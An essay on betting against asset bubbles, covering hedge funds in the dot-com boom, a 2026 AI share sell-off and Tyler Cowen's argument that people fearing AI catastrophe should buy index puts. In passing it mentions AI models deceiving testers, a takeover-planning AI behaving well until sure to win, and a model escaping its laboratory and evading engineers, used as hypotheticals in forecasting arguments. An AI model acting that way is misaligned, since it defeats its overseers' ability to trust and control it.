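Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, studied the shareholdings of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000, using the quarterly reports that large investors must file with the US securities regulator. They took the managers' names from lists published before 1998, so that the sample would not favour those who later did well. They defined technology shares as those of the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales, many of which had no profits to compare with the price. These shares quadrupled in value in about two years, peaked in March 2000, and lost more than half of their gains by the end of that year.

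At the peak, technology shares made up 31% of the managers' shareholdings, compared with 21% of the whole market. The managers had bought most heavily in the third quarter of 1999, when they raised technology shares from 16% to 29% of their holdings. Over the next five months, technology shares almost doubled in value.

The filings leave out short positions, so a manager could have owned many technology shares and still been betting against the sector. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked for this using the funds' monthly returns, because a fund that is short technology does badly in months when technology beats the market. The returns of the five largest managers' funds suggested that technology made up about 49% of their shareholdings after subtracting shorts. Specialist short-selling funds did bet against technology, but they began to target it only after July 1999 and managed about 0.3% of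 all hedge fund money.

Hedge fund managers' timing suggests that they had noticed the technology bubble. Their funds owned 0.54% of the typical technology company's shares one quarter before the price peaked, 0.40% by the end of the peak quarter, and less after that. Meanwhile, they moved money into technology shares that were still rising. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings every quarter beat similar shares by about 4.5% over the next three months. Copying their other holdings brought no such advantage.

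With only three years of data, the 4.5% is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The managers as a group also never left the sector, and at the peak technology shares still made up more of their portfolios than of the market. They avoided much of the fall by choosing which technology shares to own and when to sell them.

### Why informed traders wait for one another

A 2003 model by Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier explains why someone might buy at a price they know is too high. No trader can end a boom alone. In 1999 the largest hedge funds rarely had more than $20 billion, while the companies on Nasdaq were worth over $5 trillion. The boom ends when enough traders sell at about the same time, but they notice the overpricing at different times. A trader who has just concluded that shares are overpriced can't tell whether she is among the first or the last to notice.

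Suppose ten equally large funds discover, one each month, that shares are overpriced, and the boom ends once three of them have sold. If each sold immediately, the boom would end two months after the first discovery. But a fund that expects the others to hold for a while does better to hold too, since prices keep rising. The boom can therefore continue even after all ten know the shares are overpriced. Francesco Franzoni's lecture notes *Empirical Asset Pricing* (2020) call the danger of moving at a different time from everyone else synchronization risk.

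Simple arithmetic shows how strong the reason to wait can be. Suppose AI shares rise 3% a month more than a bank deposit while the boom lasts, and fall 40% in the month it ends. If p is the chance that it ends this month, the owner's average gain is

(1 − p) × 3% − p × 40%

This is positive when p is below 3 ÷ 43, or about 7%. A short position makes money on average only when p is above that level.

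| Fall when the boom ends | Owning the shares pays if the chance of its ending this month is below |
|---|---|
| 20% | 13.0% |
| 40% | 7.0% |
| 60% | 4.8% |

A forecaster who gives the boom a 5% chance of ending each month believes there is an 84% chance that it will end within three years. Yet if she expects prices to fall 40% when it ends and cares only about her average return, she should own the shares this month. As the boom goes on, prices have further to fall, and once she expects a 60% fall she should sell.

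The hedge funds' behaviour fits this model but doesn't prove it. In another model, by Bradford De Long and colleagues, informed traders buy on good news because they expect rising prices to attract less informed buyers, to whom they can then sell. Trading this way would produce much the same filings.

George Soros's firm moved against the internet boom too soon. Its chief investment officer, Stanley Druckenmiller, later said that in 1999 "we were too early in calling the bursting of the internet bubble". In the third quarter of that year the firm raised technology from under 20% of its shareholdings to about 60%, and its Quantum Fund attracted new money. The firm was still heavily invested when technology shares began to fall, and clients then withdrew money.

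### A mispricing that anyone could see

Betting against a bubble is hard partly because nobody can be sure what the shares are worth. In March 2000 traders found a case without that doubt, which Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler later made famous. The network equipment company 3Com had sold a small part of Palm, its handheld computer business, to the public, and said it would give its remaining Palm shares to its own shareholders, 1.525 for each 3Com share. According to Franzoni's notes, Palm traded at $95.06 and 3Com at $81.81.

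The Palm shares promised with each 3Com share were worth 1.525 × $95.06, or $144.97, so 3Com's price implied that the rest of the company was worth minus $63 a share. A trader could buy one 3Com share, short 1.525 Palm shares, and repay the lender with the Palm shares 3Com later handed out. She would keep the $63 and own a share in the rest of 3Com, which could not be worth less than zero.

Few traders could do this because hardly any Palm shares were available to borrow. Those who found some paid about 30% a year, or roughly $43 on a $145 position. At that rate, the fee would have taken about 17 months to add up to the $63, but 3Com handed out the shares in July 2000, so the fee alone can't explain why the gap lasted. Most traders who wanted to short Palm couldn't, and many of its buyers either didn't know about the cheaper route through 3Com or didn't care.

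Franzoni's notes also describe a study by Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford, which found 82 cases between 1985 and 2000 in which a company was worth less than its stake in another. In about 30% of them, the gap never closed as a trader would expect, for example because the parent company went bankrupt or someone bought it. Half of the gaps that did close took 92 days or less, but the slowest took 2,796 days, more than seven and a half years. Share lenders demanded their shares back early in about 15% of cases.

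By contrast, shares in large listed AI companies are easy and cheap to borrow. The Palm problem could return if a well-known AI developer listed only a small part of its shares. While a developer is still private, nobody can short its shares.

### Julian Robertson and Michael Burry

Julian Robertson ran Tiger Management, one of the largest hedge fund firms of the 1990s, and refused to buy internet shares. In 1999 he sold almost all his technology shares. Brunnermeier and Nagel estimate from the returns of Tiger's Jaguar Fund that the fund was also short the sector, by about 12% of its shareholdings. Jaguar fell behind funds that owned technology shares, and clients began to leave. In October 1999 Tiger extended the notice period for withdrawals from three months to six, but Jaguar still lost about 25% of its assets to withdrawals in the last quarter of that year. Robertson announced in March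 2000 that he was closing the firm, just as technology shares started to tumble.

Julian Robertson's short position was small, so betting against the bubble can't have caused most of Tiger's trouble. Staying out of it was enough to lose clients, who could compare his returns with those of managers like Soros.

Michael Burry faced the same pressure in his earlier trade. According to Michael Lewis's *The Big Short* (2010), Burry began in 2005 to buy contracts that would pay him if bonds backed by risky American mortgages defaulted. He owed regular premiums and, like the buyer of a put, could lose no more than those premiums. In 2006, when house prices had barely begun to fall, his fund lost about 18% while the stock market rose, and clients demanded their money back. Burry refused to release the part tied up in the mortgage contracts, and some clients threatened to sue him. The mortgages failed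 in 2007, and the clients who remained made more than $700 million.

Burry survived because he could stop withdrawals, whereas Robertson could only delay them. Burry also had a better idea of when he would be proved right, because many of the loans he bet against had low introductory rates that ended after about two years. The AI boom has no comparable date. Even Burry's success didn't win back his clients' trust, and he closed that fund in 2008. Both cases are famous because of how they ended, so we can't tell from them how often such bets succeed.

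### Ways around the limits

Some traders with little money do correct wrong prices. Ljungqvist and Qian (2014), in *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?*, studied small short sellers who spent a lot investigating companies that they thought were overvalued and whose shares were very difficult to short. The short sellers bet against the shares with their own limited funds, then published their findings. Shareholders sold, the price fell, and the short sellers profited.

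Publishing solves the waiting problem because everyone learns the evidence at once. Suppose an investigator shorts $1 million of shares in a company worth $500 million, then publishes proof that half of its customers don't exist. Her sale hardly moves the price. But if shareholders believe her, the price may halve within days, and she makes $500,000 too quickly for borrowing fees or margin calls to matter.

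Publishing evidence against a company works best when shareholders can check it quickly, especially since they know the short seller profits if they panic. Shareholders can't quickly tell whether Burry or Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is right about how long AI chips last. Someone who expects the whole boom to fail has even less evidence to publish that would prove the case within a week.

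Other traders avoid the limits by raising money in advance that clients can't withdraw. Hombert and Thesmar's *Limits of Limits of Arbitrage* models funds that choose their financing before they know whether assets will be mispriced. Those that secure such money should recover more strongly after a bad period, because they can keep their positions while others have to sell. Hombert and Thesmar found support for this in a sample of hedge funds, some of which restrict withdrawals.

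Their model also predicts that the advantage shrinks when many funds have stable money, because they compete for the same cheap assets. So the Shleifer–Vishny result, in which clients leave at the worst moment, describes funds that failed to protect themselves. But a three-year restriction on withdrawals wouldn't have saved a fund that began shorting technology stocks in 1996.

### Why Steve Eisman held back

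Steve Eisman, another investor whom *The Big Short* made famous, is one of the better-known critics of the AI boom. The Information's *Why Wall Street’s Big, Bad Bears Aren’t Ready to Bet Against AI* lists him among those who still hadn't bet on its end. According to the Chinese site 金融界, he said in an interview on 29 October 2026 that he thought AI shares were close to a tipping point and that he had shorted many shares he also owned. Gains on one side of such a position offset losses on the other, so it protected him from a fall but wouldn't have earned him anything from one.

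His doubts centred on the companies that build the leading AI models. He cited an analysis of Anthropic's figures in which revenue fell from 2.08 times equipment spending in the second quarter to 1.7 times in the third. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public but had not yet done so, so he couldn't short it. He could have shorted listed companies that depend on AI, such as Nvidia, but he said that technology could not be separated from the rest of the stock market and the economy, and that too many forces in the market would work against him. If so, betting against AI is close to betting against all shares, which have usually risen.

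In another Chinese-language report, by 华尔街见闻, Eisman named a price war and weakening profits at the model companies as the main risks, but said nobody knows when they will matter. In terms of the table above, he expected a large fall but could not say whether the chance of it this month was 3% or 10%.

### The sell-off of October and November

By the time Eisman spoke, AI shares had been falling for weeks. In mid-October, high US inflation figures made investors expect further interest rate rises, which hurt companies that borrow to build data centres. Hedge funds sold AI shares for six trading days in a row, according to Goldman Sachs figures in AsiaOne's *Global hedge funds hammered by AI selloff this week* (2026). On 15 October, South Korea's main share index, which depends heavily on chip makers, fell 8%.

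Over the whole month, an index of semiconductor shares fell about 16% and the data centre company CoreWeave fell about 37%, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds increase short bets against Big Tech*. Yet the S&P 500 gained about 5% if its companies are weighted equally rather than by size. Eisman was wrong about October, at least, since someone who shorted chip makers and bought equal amounts of every S&P 500 company would have done very well.

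Nvidia held up until the end of October. On 28 October it was the world's most valuable company, at $5.2 trillion. The next day the first reports about Huang's conduct appeared, and the board opened an investigation. The shares fell 9.3% on 5 November, when AI shares dropped generally. Huang resigned later that month, and by Friday 20 November the share price had fallen to about $125.50, 42% below its level on 28 October. The $125.50 price follows from *Jensen Huang is Back* (Singh, 2026), which reports that the shares stood at $166.60 at midday on Monday 23 November, up 32.7% from Friday's close.

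Shares had jumped because Jensen Huang had returned as Nvidia's chief executive. AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang's stunning Nvidia return sparks relief for battered AI trade* (2026) says his return halted a slide that had pushed the S&P 500 into a correction, usually a fall of at least 10% from its peak. But Nvidia dropped about 8% on Tuesday, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Huang’s Return Fails to Ease Doubts as Nvidia Shares Slide* (2026).

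### Who gained and who lost

Nvidia's short sellers made an estimated $14.7 billion in the ten trading days from 28 October to 10 November. Hillerberg (2026), in *Nvidia short sellers beat GameStop*, calls this the most that short sellers had made on any US share over ten trading days in at least ten years. The data company ORTEX makes these estimates by multiplying the number of shares sold short by the change in price. They leave out the short sellers' other holdings, which many had probably shorted Nvidia to protect, as Eisman did.

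Nothing suggests that short sellers saw the fall coming. The number of Nvidia shares sold short dropped from 313 million on 23 October to 304 million on 26 October, three days before the first report about Huang. The number then hardly changed until 10 November, when they bought back about 26 million shares and took their profits.

On 23 November, traders who were still short Nvidia lost an estimated $12.2 billion on paper, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia short sellers face $12.2 billion in paper losses* (2026). The table shows a short position's gain or loss before fees, as a share of its starting value, depending on when the trader opened it.

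| Shorted on | Result by 10 November ($168.89) | Result by 20 November (about $125.50) | Result by midday on 23 November ($166.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October at $217.94 | +23% | +42% | +24% |
| 10 November at $168.89 | – | +26% | +1% |
| 20 November at about $125.50 | – | – | −33% |

Someone who shorted on 10 November and kept the position had lost almost all of their gain by Monday lunchtime. A fund with $100 million of capital that was short $300 million of Nvidia on the Friday would have lost $98 million.

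The fall is also poor evidence that those who bet against AI were right about it. Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, notes that about a quarter of Nvidia's market value on the Monday came from the rise after Huang's return. Investors were judging Huang's importance to Nvidia. Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Is the AI Trade Broken, or Did Hedge Funds Just Get Squeezed?* that Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year. Its data centre revenue that quarter was $89 billion, more than ten times the level that would have counted as a crash in the private bet between Remmelt and Marcus.

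Most hedge funds lost money in October. Funds that pick individual shares were down 2.9% in the week to 15 October alone. Market-neutral funds short about as much as they own, aiming to make money whichever way the market moves. They lost 2.48%, their worst October on record, while the S&P 500 lost 0.87%, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*. Many of them owned the same popular AI shares, and the shares they had shorted did not fall enough to cover the losses. Renaissance Technologies, which trades by computer model, gained 6%, according to Hedgeweek.

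Funds that had ridden the boom were often still ahead for the year. The stock pickers were up 14.3% for 2026 even after their bad week. Thoelcke reports that Vara, a fund focused on AI, lost 33% in October and was still up on the year, so it must have gained at least 49% by the end of September. China-focused stock pickers lost 11% in October but were still up 16% for the year, according to *Chinese Hedge Funds Suffered Double-Digit Losses in October’s AI Selloff* (2026).

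These figures resemble the dot-com results in that owning the overpriced shares paid well until the fall, but there is less sign of the well-timed exits that Brunnermeier and Nagel found. Hunjin Capital in China did leave in time, cutting its shares in AI hardware from May and June and holding almost none by the end of September. Another Chinese manager bought more as prices fell. Comparing hedge funds in the two episodes properly will require analysing the filings for late 2026.

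### How much an AI bust can pay

The autumn sell-off is the best evidence so far for people who say "just bet against it." Shares in large AI companies fell a long way, exchanges stayed open, and short sellers could close their positions and spend the profit. None of the obstacles that make an extinction contract worthless applied. Burry sold most of his puts at a profit, and a careful person who opened a small short position in late October would still have been up more than 20% after Huang's return.

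But short sellers made only a small fraction of what shareholders lost. Nvidia's market value fell by more than $1 trillion between 28 October and 10 November, and short sellers made $14.7 billion, little more than 1% of that. They could hardly have made more, because only about 1.2% of the company's freely traded shares were sold short. For most people with doubts about AI, the reward for being right was avoiding a loss by selling early. That reward doesn't appear in any list of winning trades, and someone who sold in early 2025 also missed the gains that followed.

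Owners selling their shares also lowered prices more than short sellers did. Goldman Sachs found that hedge funds' selling in mid-October came mainly from shares they held and less from new short positions, according to *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026). More funds opened shorts on Nvidia, Amazon, Apple and Meta during October, but prices had already started to fall. Bloomberg News strategist Michael Ball thought one of November's rebounds came largely from traders rushing to close shorts and puts.

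Lange (2026) reports in *Steve Eisman Says "Stock Picking Is Back"* that, on the day of Nvidia's rebound, Eisman said AI was "no longer one trade" and that choosing individual shares was worthwhile again. If he is right, it is easier to bet on a bust in one part of the industry. A forecaster who thinks data centre companies have borrowed too much can short them and buy shares in companies that use AI, which protects her if the whole market rises. But she has to be right about which companies will suffer as well as when.

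Few investors shorted the boom, but many may have doubted it. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's account, an investor who is 84% sure of a crash within three years may still buy today. Her purchase raises the price as much as a believer's would, so an outsider who sees only the price and the number of shares sold short will mistake her for an optimist.

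## Whether fear of AI catastrophe implies betting against the stock market

Tyler Cowen argues that people who think AI may kill everyone should hold at least a small bet against the stock market, and that those who don't probably believe it less strongly than they say. Someone who doubts the AI boom may still own AI shares because she can't tell when it will end, but Cowen doesn't accept uncertain timing as an excuse for people who fear catastrophe.

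### Cowen's challenge

Cowen made the argument in October 2024, after people at a conference in Berkeley insisted to him that the end would come as a complete surprise. He answered them in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, a post on the blog he co-writes, and returned to the subject in August 2026 in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*. His case has four premises:

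- Most AI catastrophes would begin with a stage of visible trouble, well before everyone died.
- Share prices would fall during that stage.
- Worriers can afford to bet on the fall. Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that pay only after a large drop, and keeping the rest of one's savings in shares.
- The winnings would be useful. The worrier could even send them to Somalia to relieve suffering in the years before the end.

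Cowen thinks few people worried about AI have bought such puts, and suggests that "deep down" they sense AI won't be that bad. He doesn't count owning Nvidia shares as evidence of conviction, because shares tend to earn a normal return even if their owner is wrong about AI.

Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024) lists ten replies that Cowen considers mistaken, including "Why should I have to gamble?" and "But I don't know when the world is going to end!" He aimed the post at effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. In an addendum, he says the bet requires doom to be bad for share prices at some point, once people recognise that it might be coming. It doesn't require today's prices to be right, and he says that if investors price distant risks badly, that is one more reason to buy puts.

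### Would anyone see it coming?

One critic replied on Twitter that AIs would control all infrastructure before any humans began to worry about a takeover. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen points out that the critic is already a human worried about a takeover. If today's evidence persuaded him, a growing number of cyberattacks and other incidents should persuade others too. If no future evidence would persuade anyone else, Cowen asks why the critic is so confident now. He calls the critic's position absurd, though he concedes it isn't strictly self-contradictory.

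This is a good answer to someone worried by things anyone can observe, such as AI models deceiving their testers. It is a weaker answer to someone who fears that an AI planning a takeover would behave well until it was sure to win. That person reached her view by reasoning about what a clever AI would do, and she expects the last years before a takeover to look reassuring.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different objection to the claim by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish that fear of extinction should raise interest rates. He argues that traders profit by buying early and selling later, once everyone agrees about what has happened. This works for an election because everyone eventually agrees who won, but if AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to agree that it did. He also thinks it very unlikely that most people would agree two years in advance that AI was going to kill them. A professional trader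 who bet on doom would be dead if she were right, and embarrassed and out of a job if she were wrong. He imagines that the best-informed traders would place no trade and spend the final week on holiday with their families.

So Cowen sees share prices as a rough measure of how likely investors think an AI catastrophe is, while Yudkowsky thinks they show only that investors don't expect most people to become convinced of one within a few years.

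Yudkowsky's objection is stronger against a bet on interest rates than against puts. A put gains value when investors become frightened of anything, including a blackout or a war, even if none of them believe in extinction. Yudkowsky himself mentions someone who reported huge profits early in the Covid pandemic from guessing that people would soon notice the virus and pay more for puts. He and Cowen disagree about whether AI would give investors something similar to notice.

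The damage would also have to be large for a bet against the market to pay off. Cowen mocks worriers who find "$100 billion in added cyber costs" too mundane to care about. If AI-run attacks cost S&P 500 companies that much every year forever, and investors valued a permanent yearly loss at 25 times its size, the companies would lose $2.5 trillion in value, or about 4% of the roughly $60 trillion they are worth. That would be a serious loss, but a put that pays only after a 30% fall would still expire worthless.

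### Would share prices fall?

The journalist Tom Chivers told Cowen that his median expectation was an enormous boost to the economy, which would make shorting a terrible idea. He also saw a smaller risk that AI kills everyone, in which case shorting would be pointless. Cowen suggested buying puts that pay only after a large fall and holding shares with the rest of the money.

A put can be worth buying when the chance of a crash is 6%, even if the median outcome is a boom. This answers the first half of Chivers's objection. But Chivers describes two outcomes, enormous growth and sudden death, and puts pay off in neither. Cowen's argument depends on a third outcome, in which shares have crashed and people are still alive.

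Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, goes further and argues that fear of AI is a reason to expect shares to rise. The people he calls "safetyists" believe that AI will become transformative and that this might cause extinction. Only the first belief matters much to most investors. He reports that they advised him to buy Nvidia or get a job at Anthropic that paid partly in shares, and that both would have paid off well. Some recommend buying large amounts of index calls that pay only if the whole market soars. He says the opposite of their view, in investment terms, is "it's all a bubble".

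A standard formula for share prices shows how both men could be right:

price = next year's dividend ÷ (yearly return investors want − yearly growth of dividends)

Suppose investors want 7% and expect dividends to grow by 3%. A share then costs 25 times its dividend. If they come to see a 3% yearly chance of extinction, they want 10%, and the price falls to about 14 times the dividend, a drop of 43%. This is the crash that Cowen has in mind. But if the same news about AI also leads them to expect dividends to grow by 6%, the share still costs 25 times its dividend. Prices fall only if fear grows faster than hopes of profit. (Faster growth in the whole economy would also raise the return that investors want, so the two effects cancel fully only if companies' profits outgrow the economy.)

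A 2024 post on the blog Model Thinking, *The end times portfolio is long*, discusses what someone should own if she thinks she may not live to spend her savings. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reprints much of it. In the model, an investor chooses how much to spend each year and how to divide her savings between a safe bond, AI shares and other shares. Her estimate of the chance of doom affects how much she spends but not how she divides her savings, because it cancels out, as it did in the choice between a bond and a "no" bet on extinction. Under the logarithmic rule, she should spend a fraction of her savings each year equal to her impatience plus the yearly chance of doom. With $500,000 and an impatience of 1%, she spends $5,000 a year if she sees no danger and $35,000 if she puts the yearly chance of doom at 6%, but she keeps the same proportion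 of her savings in shares in both cases.

In the model, shorting can still make sense, but as a way to reduce the risk of owning AI shares. Suppose AI shares beat bonds by 15 percentage points a year with a volatility of 30%, and other shares beat them by 4 points with a volatility of 16%. If the correlation between the two is above 0.5, the investor should short the other shares. This resembles Leopold Aschenbrenner's combination of owning AI shares and shorting software shares.

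This is a sound reply to the claim that people who expect to die should short shares. It doesn't refute Cowen, because the model assumes that the average return and volatility of shares never change, and so leaves out the panic his bet depends on.

### The Citrini essay

In February 2026, many investors read a frightening story about AI over a weekend and traded on the Monday. The story was *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published by a small firm, Citrini Research, and written with Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028. In Lichtenberg's (2026) summary, AI has replaced so many office workers that unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 has fallen 38%. The trouble begins because AI works well enough that companies no longer need these workers, who can then no longer afford what the companies sell.

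On Monday 23 February the Dow Jones fell by about 800 points, or less than 2%, according to Fintool's *A Viral Substack Post Is Tanking the Stock Market* (2026). It is uncertain how much of the fall the essay caused. Investors were also worried about tariffs, which most of the financial press blamed that day, as TheStreet Pro noted. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Talking with Barry Ritholtz*, repeated reports that the essay had played a part but said he did not know whether they were true. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. Most shares other than those of credit card companies seem to have recovered quickly.

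Even so, the episode supports Cowen in one respect, because it shows that investors can react to a bad AI scenario long before it happens, even if most of them don't believe it. It also counts against the idea that successful AI must lift the whole market. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* explains that until recently most people assumed higher productivity and lower wage bills would benefit software, accounting and legal firms. After the essay, investors worried that AI could destroy those firms' business models.

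But nobody dies in the Citrini scenario, so investors who believed it expected to be alive but poorer in 2028, which gave them an ordinary reason to sell.

The scenario also shows how easily a put can fail to pay out in a crash. The S&P 500 stood at about 6,850 when the essay came out. In the story it nears 8,000 in October 2026, then falls 38% to about 4,960 by June 2028. A put bought in February 2026 with a strike price 30% below the index, at about 4,800, would have paid nothing even if it had lasted until June 2028. Cowen is right that nobody needs ten-year options, because a buyer who renews every year can raise the strike price as the market climbs. But if the fall in the story had been steady, the index would have lost about 25% in the first year and less after that, so one-year puts with strike prices 30% below the index would have expired worthless. Their owner could have made money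 only by selling them early, while other investors were frightened.

### Three paths to the same end

The forecaster's puts from the earlier example cost $10,000 a year and pay $200,000 if shares crash within the year. They return more on average than a 4% bond if the yearly chance of a crash is above 5.2%. Suppose ordinary slumps account for a 2.5% chance, which is roughly what the price of the puts implies if other investors expect a dollar to be worth twice as much to them after a crash.

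Now suppose the forecaster also sees a 6% chance each year that an AI catastrophe begins and ends in extinction, which comes to 46% over ten years. It could happen in three ways:

- In a **sudden catastrophe**, everyone dies before prices move, and the puts pay nothing she can use.
- In a **catastrophe after a crash**, visible trouble frightens investors first, and she collects $200,000 while there is still time to spend it.
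- In a **catastrophe during a boom**, AI companies earn more and more until the end, and her puts expire worthless every year.

The table gives the average payout from one year's puts for three forecasters who disagree about which path is most likely. The last column repeats the calculation with the yearly chance of catastrophe doubled to 12%.

| How she divides the catastrophes (sudden / after a crash / during a boom) | Chance of a crash this year | Average payout | Average payout if catastrophe is twice as likely |
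|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 80% / 10% | 7.3% | $14,600 | $24,200 |
| A third each | 4.5% | $9,000 | $13,000 |
| 60% / 10% / 30% | 3.1% | $6,200 | $7,400 |

The bond would give her $10,400. At a 6% yearly risk, the puts beat it only if she expects a crash to come first in at least 45% of catastrophes. The forecaster in the bottom row shouldn't buy them as an investment even if she thinks extinction is twice as likely as the forecaster in the top row does. So whether someone should own puts depends more on how often she expects a crash to come first than on how likely she thinks catastrophe is.

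Cowen and Chivers could therefore give the same probability of extinction and still reasonably disagree about whether to buy puts. Cowen claims that most bad scenarios include a stage of visible trouble, which puts him near the top row if that trouble is bad enough to crash the market. Yudkowsky belongs near the bottom. Yglesias's friends expect a boom and might prefer calls, which could earn a good return before the end on the third path.

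Cowen also defends the puts by noting that if she pays for them out of savings and the world ends suddenly, she will not have spent any less on herself. The money would have been useless in the bond too. He is right, and counting the bond's $10,400 only when she lives to collect it lowers the 45% to about 42%. The effect is small because in most years she survives and loses the premium.

### As financial advice

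The calculation so far treats a dollar as equally valuable before and after a crash, but Cowen recommends the puts as insurance. Suppose the forecaster would lose her job and much of her savings in a crash, so that a dollar would then be worth twice as much to her. The puts are worth buying if she thinks the yearly chance of a crash is above 2.6%, as all three forecasters in the table do. This is the best argument for his advice, and it applies most strongly to someone who works in technology, keeps her savings in shares, and thinks a crash is more likely than other investors do.

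However, as with upfront bets, money that arrives shortly before extinction may do her little good. If she normally spends $50,000 a year and has only one year left, the $200,000 is worth about as much to her as $80,000 spread over many ordinary years. She could give the money away, as Cowen suggests, or use it to campaign against the danger. But if she cares about prevention, Greg Colbourn's argument for early donations implies that she might do better to donate the $10,000 now. If a dollar donated today achieves twice as much as one donated after a crash, buying the puts is better only when the yearly chance of a crash is above 10%.

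Cowen's sums are also easier for some people to afford than for others. Spending $5,000 a year takes a tenth of a $50,000 income but 1% of $500,000 in savings. His 2024 advice to spend a small percentage of one's wealth is better.

He answers most of the practical objections well. Someone who doesn't know which companies will suffer can buy puts on a whole index. He adds that if she can't find anything to short, the danger can't be very systemic. Someone who doesn't know the date can buy new puts each year. He also expects an AI capable enough to threaten humanity to be able to explain options to beginners. That is true, but other investors could consult the same AI, so beginners could not expect to find puts that were still underpriced.

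Buying a small amount of index puts each year is reasonable for someone who fears an AI catastrophe, owns shares, would be badly hurt by a crash and expects some visible trouble before the catastrophe happens. The Model Thinking post's advice to own shares and spend more now is better for someone who expects the boom to continue until the end.

### As a test of sincerity

Someone can sincerely fear AI catastrophe and still ignore good financial advice. Suppose 5% of people who sincerely fear it buy puts, and 2% of people who exaggerate their fear do. An observer who thinks a worrier is equally likely to be sincere or exaggerating, and then learns that she owns no puts, should lower the chance that she is sincere from 50% to 49%. Cowen's inference would be strong only if most sincere people bought puts. Many people who feared nuclear war in the 1960s never bet against shares, and few would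 call them insincere for that reason.

Owning puts would be weak evidence too, because sceptics also buy them. Michael Burry held puts because he thought AI companies were overvalued. The Jerusalem Post's *AI investors hedge against losses amid tech stock selloff* describes investors using puts and credit-default swaps, which pay if a borrower defaults, to protect gains they had made from AI. Even Cowen, writing in The Free Press in August 2026, did not dismiss the possibility of an AI bubble. He thought one or more AI companies might go bankrupt while the technology kept advancing. A put holder who feared extinction would profit from such a fall even if her fear was mistaken.

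Cowen's rule that only short positions reveal conviction also has an exception. The rule holds for Nvidia shares, which people buy for many reasons, but not for the index calls that some of Yglesias's friends recommend. Those calls will probably expire worthless if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, so anyone who buys them is risking money on the belief that AI will be transformative, though not on the belief that it will be deadly. Yglesias admits that it is "a little embarrassing" for worriers that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

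People also act on their beliefs in ways that cost more than puts. Someone who leaves a $200,000 job to do safety research for $100,000 gives up $100,000 a year, ten times Cowen's larger premium. The Model Thinking post also mentions spending more today and stopping pension contributions. Either choice will leave a person worse off if the world survives, so it is stronger evidence that she fears extinction than buying a put would be.

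The conversations Cowen describes are better evidence. He named one person, the writer Aella, as effectively short the market, but as of 2024 he had never heard a worried person say they would study finance and look for a workable way to short it. Some have looked into it since his challenge and found that protection lasting many years is expensive, which is a respectable reason not to buy it. It is harder to justify the position of someone who predicts five years of worsening public disasters but keeps all their savings in an index fund and has never checked the price of a put.

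## Ways to reward forecasters before or without the disaster

A put option rewards someone who fears AI catastrophe only if shares crash before it happens. Economists and forecasting researchers have suggested other ways to pay her for being right while she can still use the money. One reason to try, according to the blog World Spirit Sock Puppet, is that people may take forecasts more seriously when they affect market prices. Governments seem unmoved when leading scientists put the risk of extinction at 10%, partly because the number is only an opinion. Investors' guesses about whether a company will go bankrupt are also opinions, but people act on them once they affect its share price.

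### Near misses

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thinks the difficulty of collecting is not the main problem with betting on extinction. In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, he points out that people who overestimate the risk gradually lose their money, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. (Futarchy is Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies with betting markets.)

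Armstrong suggests betting on near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving a nuclear power, or an accident at a biological laboratory. These are proxy events, meaning events that people can survive and verify, and that are evidence about something worse. Because they recur, traders lose money whether they underestimate or overestimate how often they happen.

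For AI, the event might be a model that copies itself out of a laboratory and evades its engineers for a week. A one-year contract on such an escape would cost little to hold, and the winners could spend their money. But an outsider who wants to know about extinction still has to decide what an escape would prove. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is on course to kill everyone. She expects an escape this year with 60% probability if it is, and 20% if it isn't. Bayes' rule then gives

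chance of an escape = 10% × 60% + 90% × 20% = 24%

chance that AI is on course to kill everyone, after an escape = (10% × 60%) ÷ 24% = 25%

The table repeats the calculation for people who start from the same 10% but disagree about how a deadly AI would behave.

| Chance of an escape if AI is deadly | Chance of an escape if it isn't | Fair price of the contract | Chance that AI is deadly, after an escape |
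|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 24 cents | 25% |
| 20% | 20% | 20 cents | 10% |
| 10% | 20% | 19 cents | 5% |

A trader who accepts the bottom row's assumptions expects a deadly AI to behave well until it is sure to win, so an escape reassures her. No market can settle which row is right. The price is also a weak guide to traders' estimates of the danger. On the top row's assumptions, a trader who put the danger at 1% would pay 20.4 cents, less than 4 cents below the price at 10%.

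Contracts on deaths might provide a firmer link, because the sizes of many kinds of disaster follow a regular pattern. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, describes it with a power law:

chance of a disaster larger than s = k × s^(−α)

Here k is a constant, and a higher α means that large disasters are rarer compared with small ones. For deaths, Hanson quotes an α of 0.41 for wars and 1.4 for terrorist attacks. Suppose traders see a 10% chance that AI will kill at least 1,000 people in one incident. Killing eight billion would mean eight million times as many deaths. The chance of that is 10% ÷ 8,000,000^0.41, or about 0.015%, if AI disasters are distributed like wars, and about one in 46 billion if they are distributed like terrorist attacks. Hanson warns that nobody has data on events that killed most of humanity, so an α that fits smaller disasters might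 not hold at that scale.

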